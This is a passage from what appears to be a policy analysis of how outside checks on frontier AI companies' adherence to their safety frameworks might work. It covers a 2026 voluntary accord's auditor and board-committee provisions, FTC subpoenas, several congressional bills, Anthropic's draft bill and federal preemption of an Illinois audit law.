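The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether controls were working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which a company could read as a request for more model testing. Since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, Anthropic might name METR and OpenAI might name one of its November assessors, and both could meet the deadline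 with people they already work with. The contract would determine whether the public learned anything new about whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks.

The board committee is to review the company's compliance with the accord, which is a different document from its safety framework. The committee is part of the company, even if its members have no other ties to it, so its review can't replace an outside check. The review may still lead managers to take the auditor's findings more seriously. The auditors report to the committee, so the public may see none of their conclusions.

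The accord carries no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her question is fair, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

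The task force may propose something firmer. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". By then, the first two deadlines will have passed, and the advisers could ask each company whom it hired, what the auditor examined and what the board committee saw.

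### The Federal Trade Commission and the bills in Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on their safeguards. The agency later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. With these powers, the FTC can compel a company to hand over the minutes and messages that an adherence reviewer would want. But it would be investigating whether the company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. If Tarn broke a promise that no customer had relied on, the FTC might see the evidence but have no case to bring, and it would not normally publish its findings.

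Three proposals in Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department its own evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law, and they differ in what they would add to outside checks:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies' own frameworks would probably remain the main yardstick for their conduct.
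- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator could ask for proof that the developer had followed its framework, but could also decide on the model's risk alone.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would not depend on an invitation, as METR's team at Anthropic does. Whether they checked adherence would depend on the task the regulator gave them, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

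Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, relies more on private evaluators and would not require them to hold a licence. This would make it easier to find enough evaluators, but other safeguards would have to ensure that they were competent and independent. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evidence that a developer had broken a promise would rarely be enough by itself.

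Federal law could also determine whether the Illinois audit requirement stays in force. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard requires third-party audits that are at least as rigorous. Davis Wright Tremaine does not find this condition in the California or New York laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, though The Next Web reported that the company called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If Congress overrode the Illinois law without imposing an equivalent duty, developers could again decide for themselves whether to have outsiders check their adherence. This could happen before the first audit report appears.
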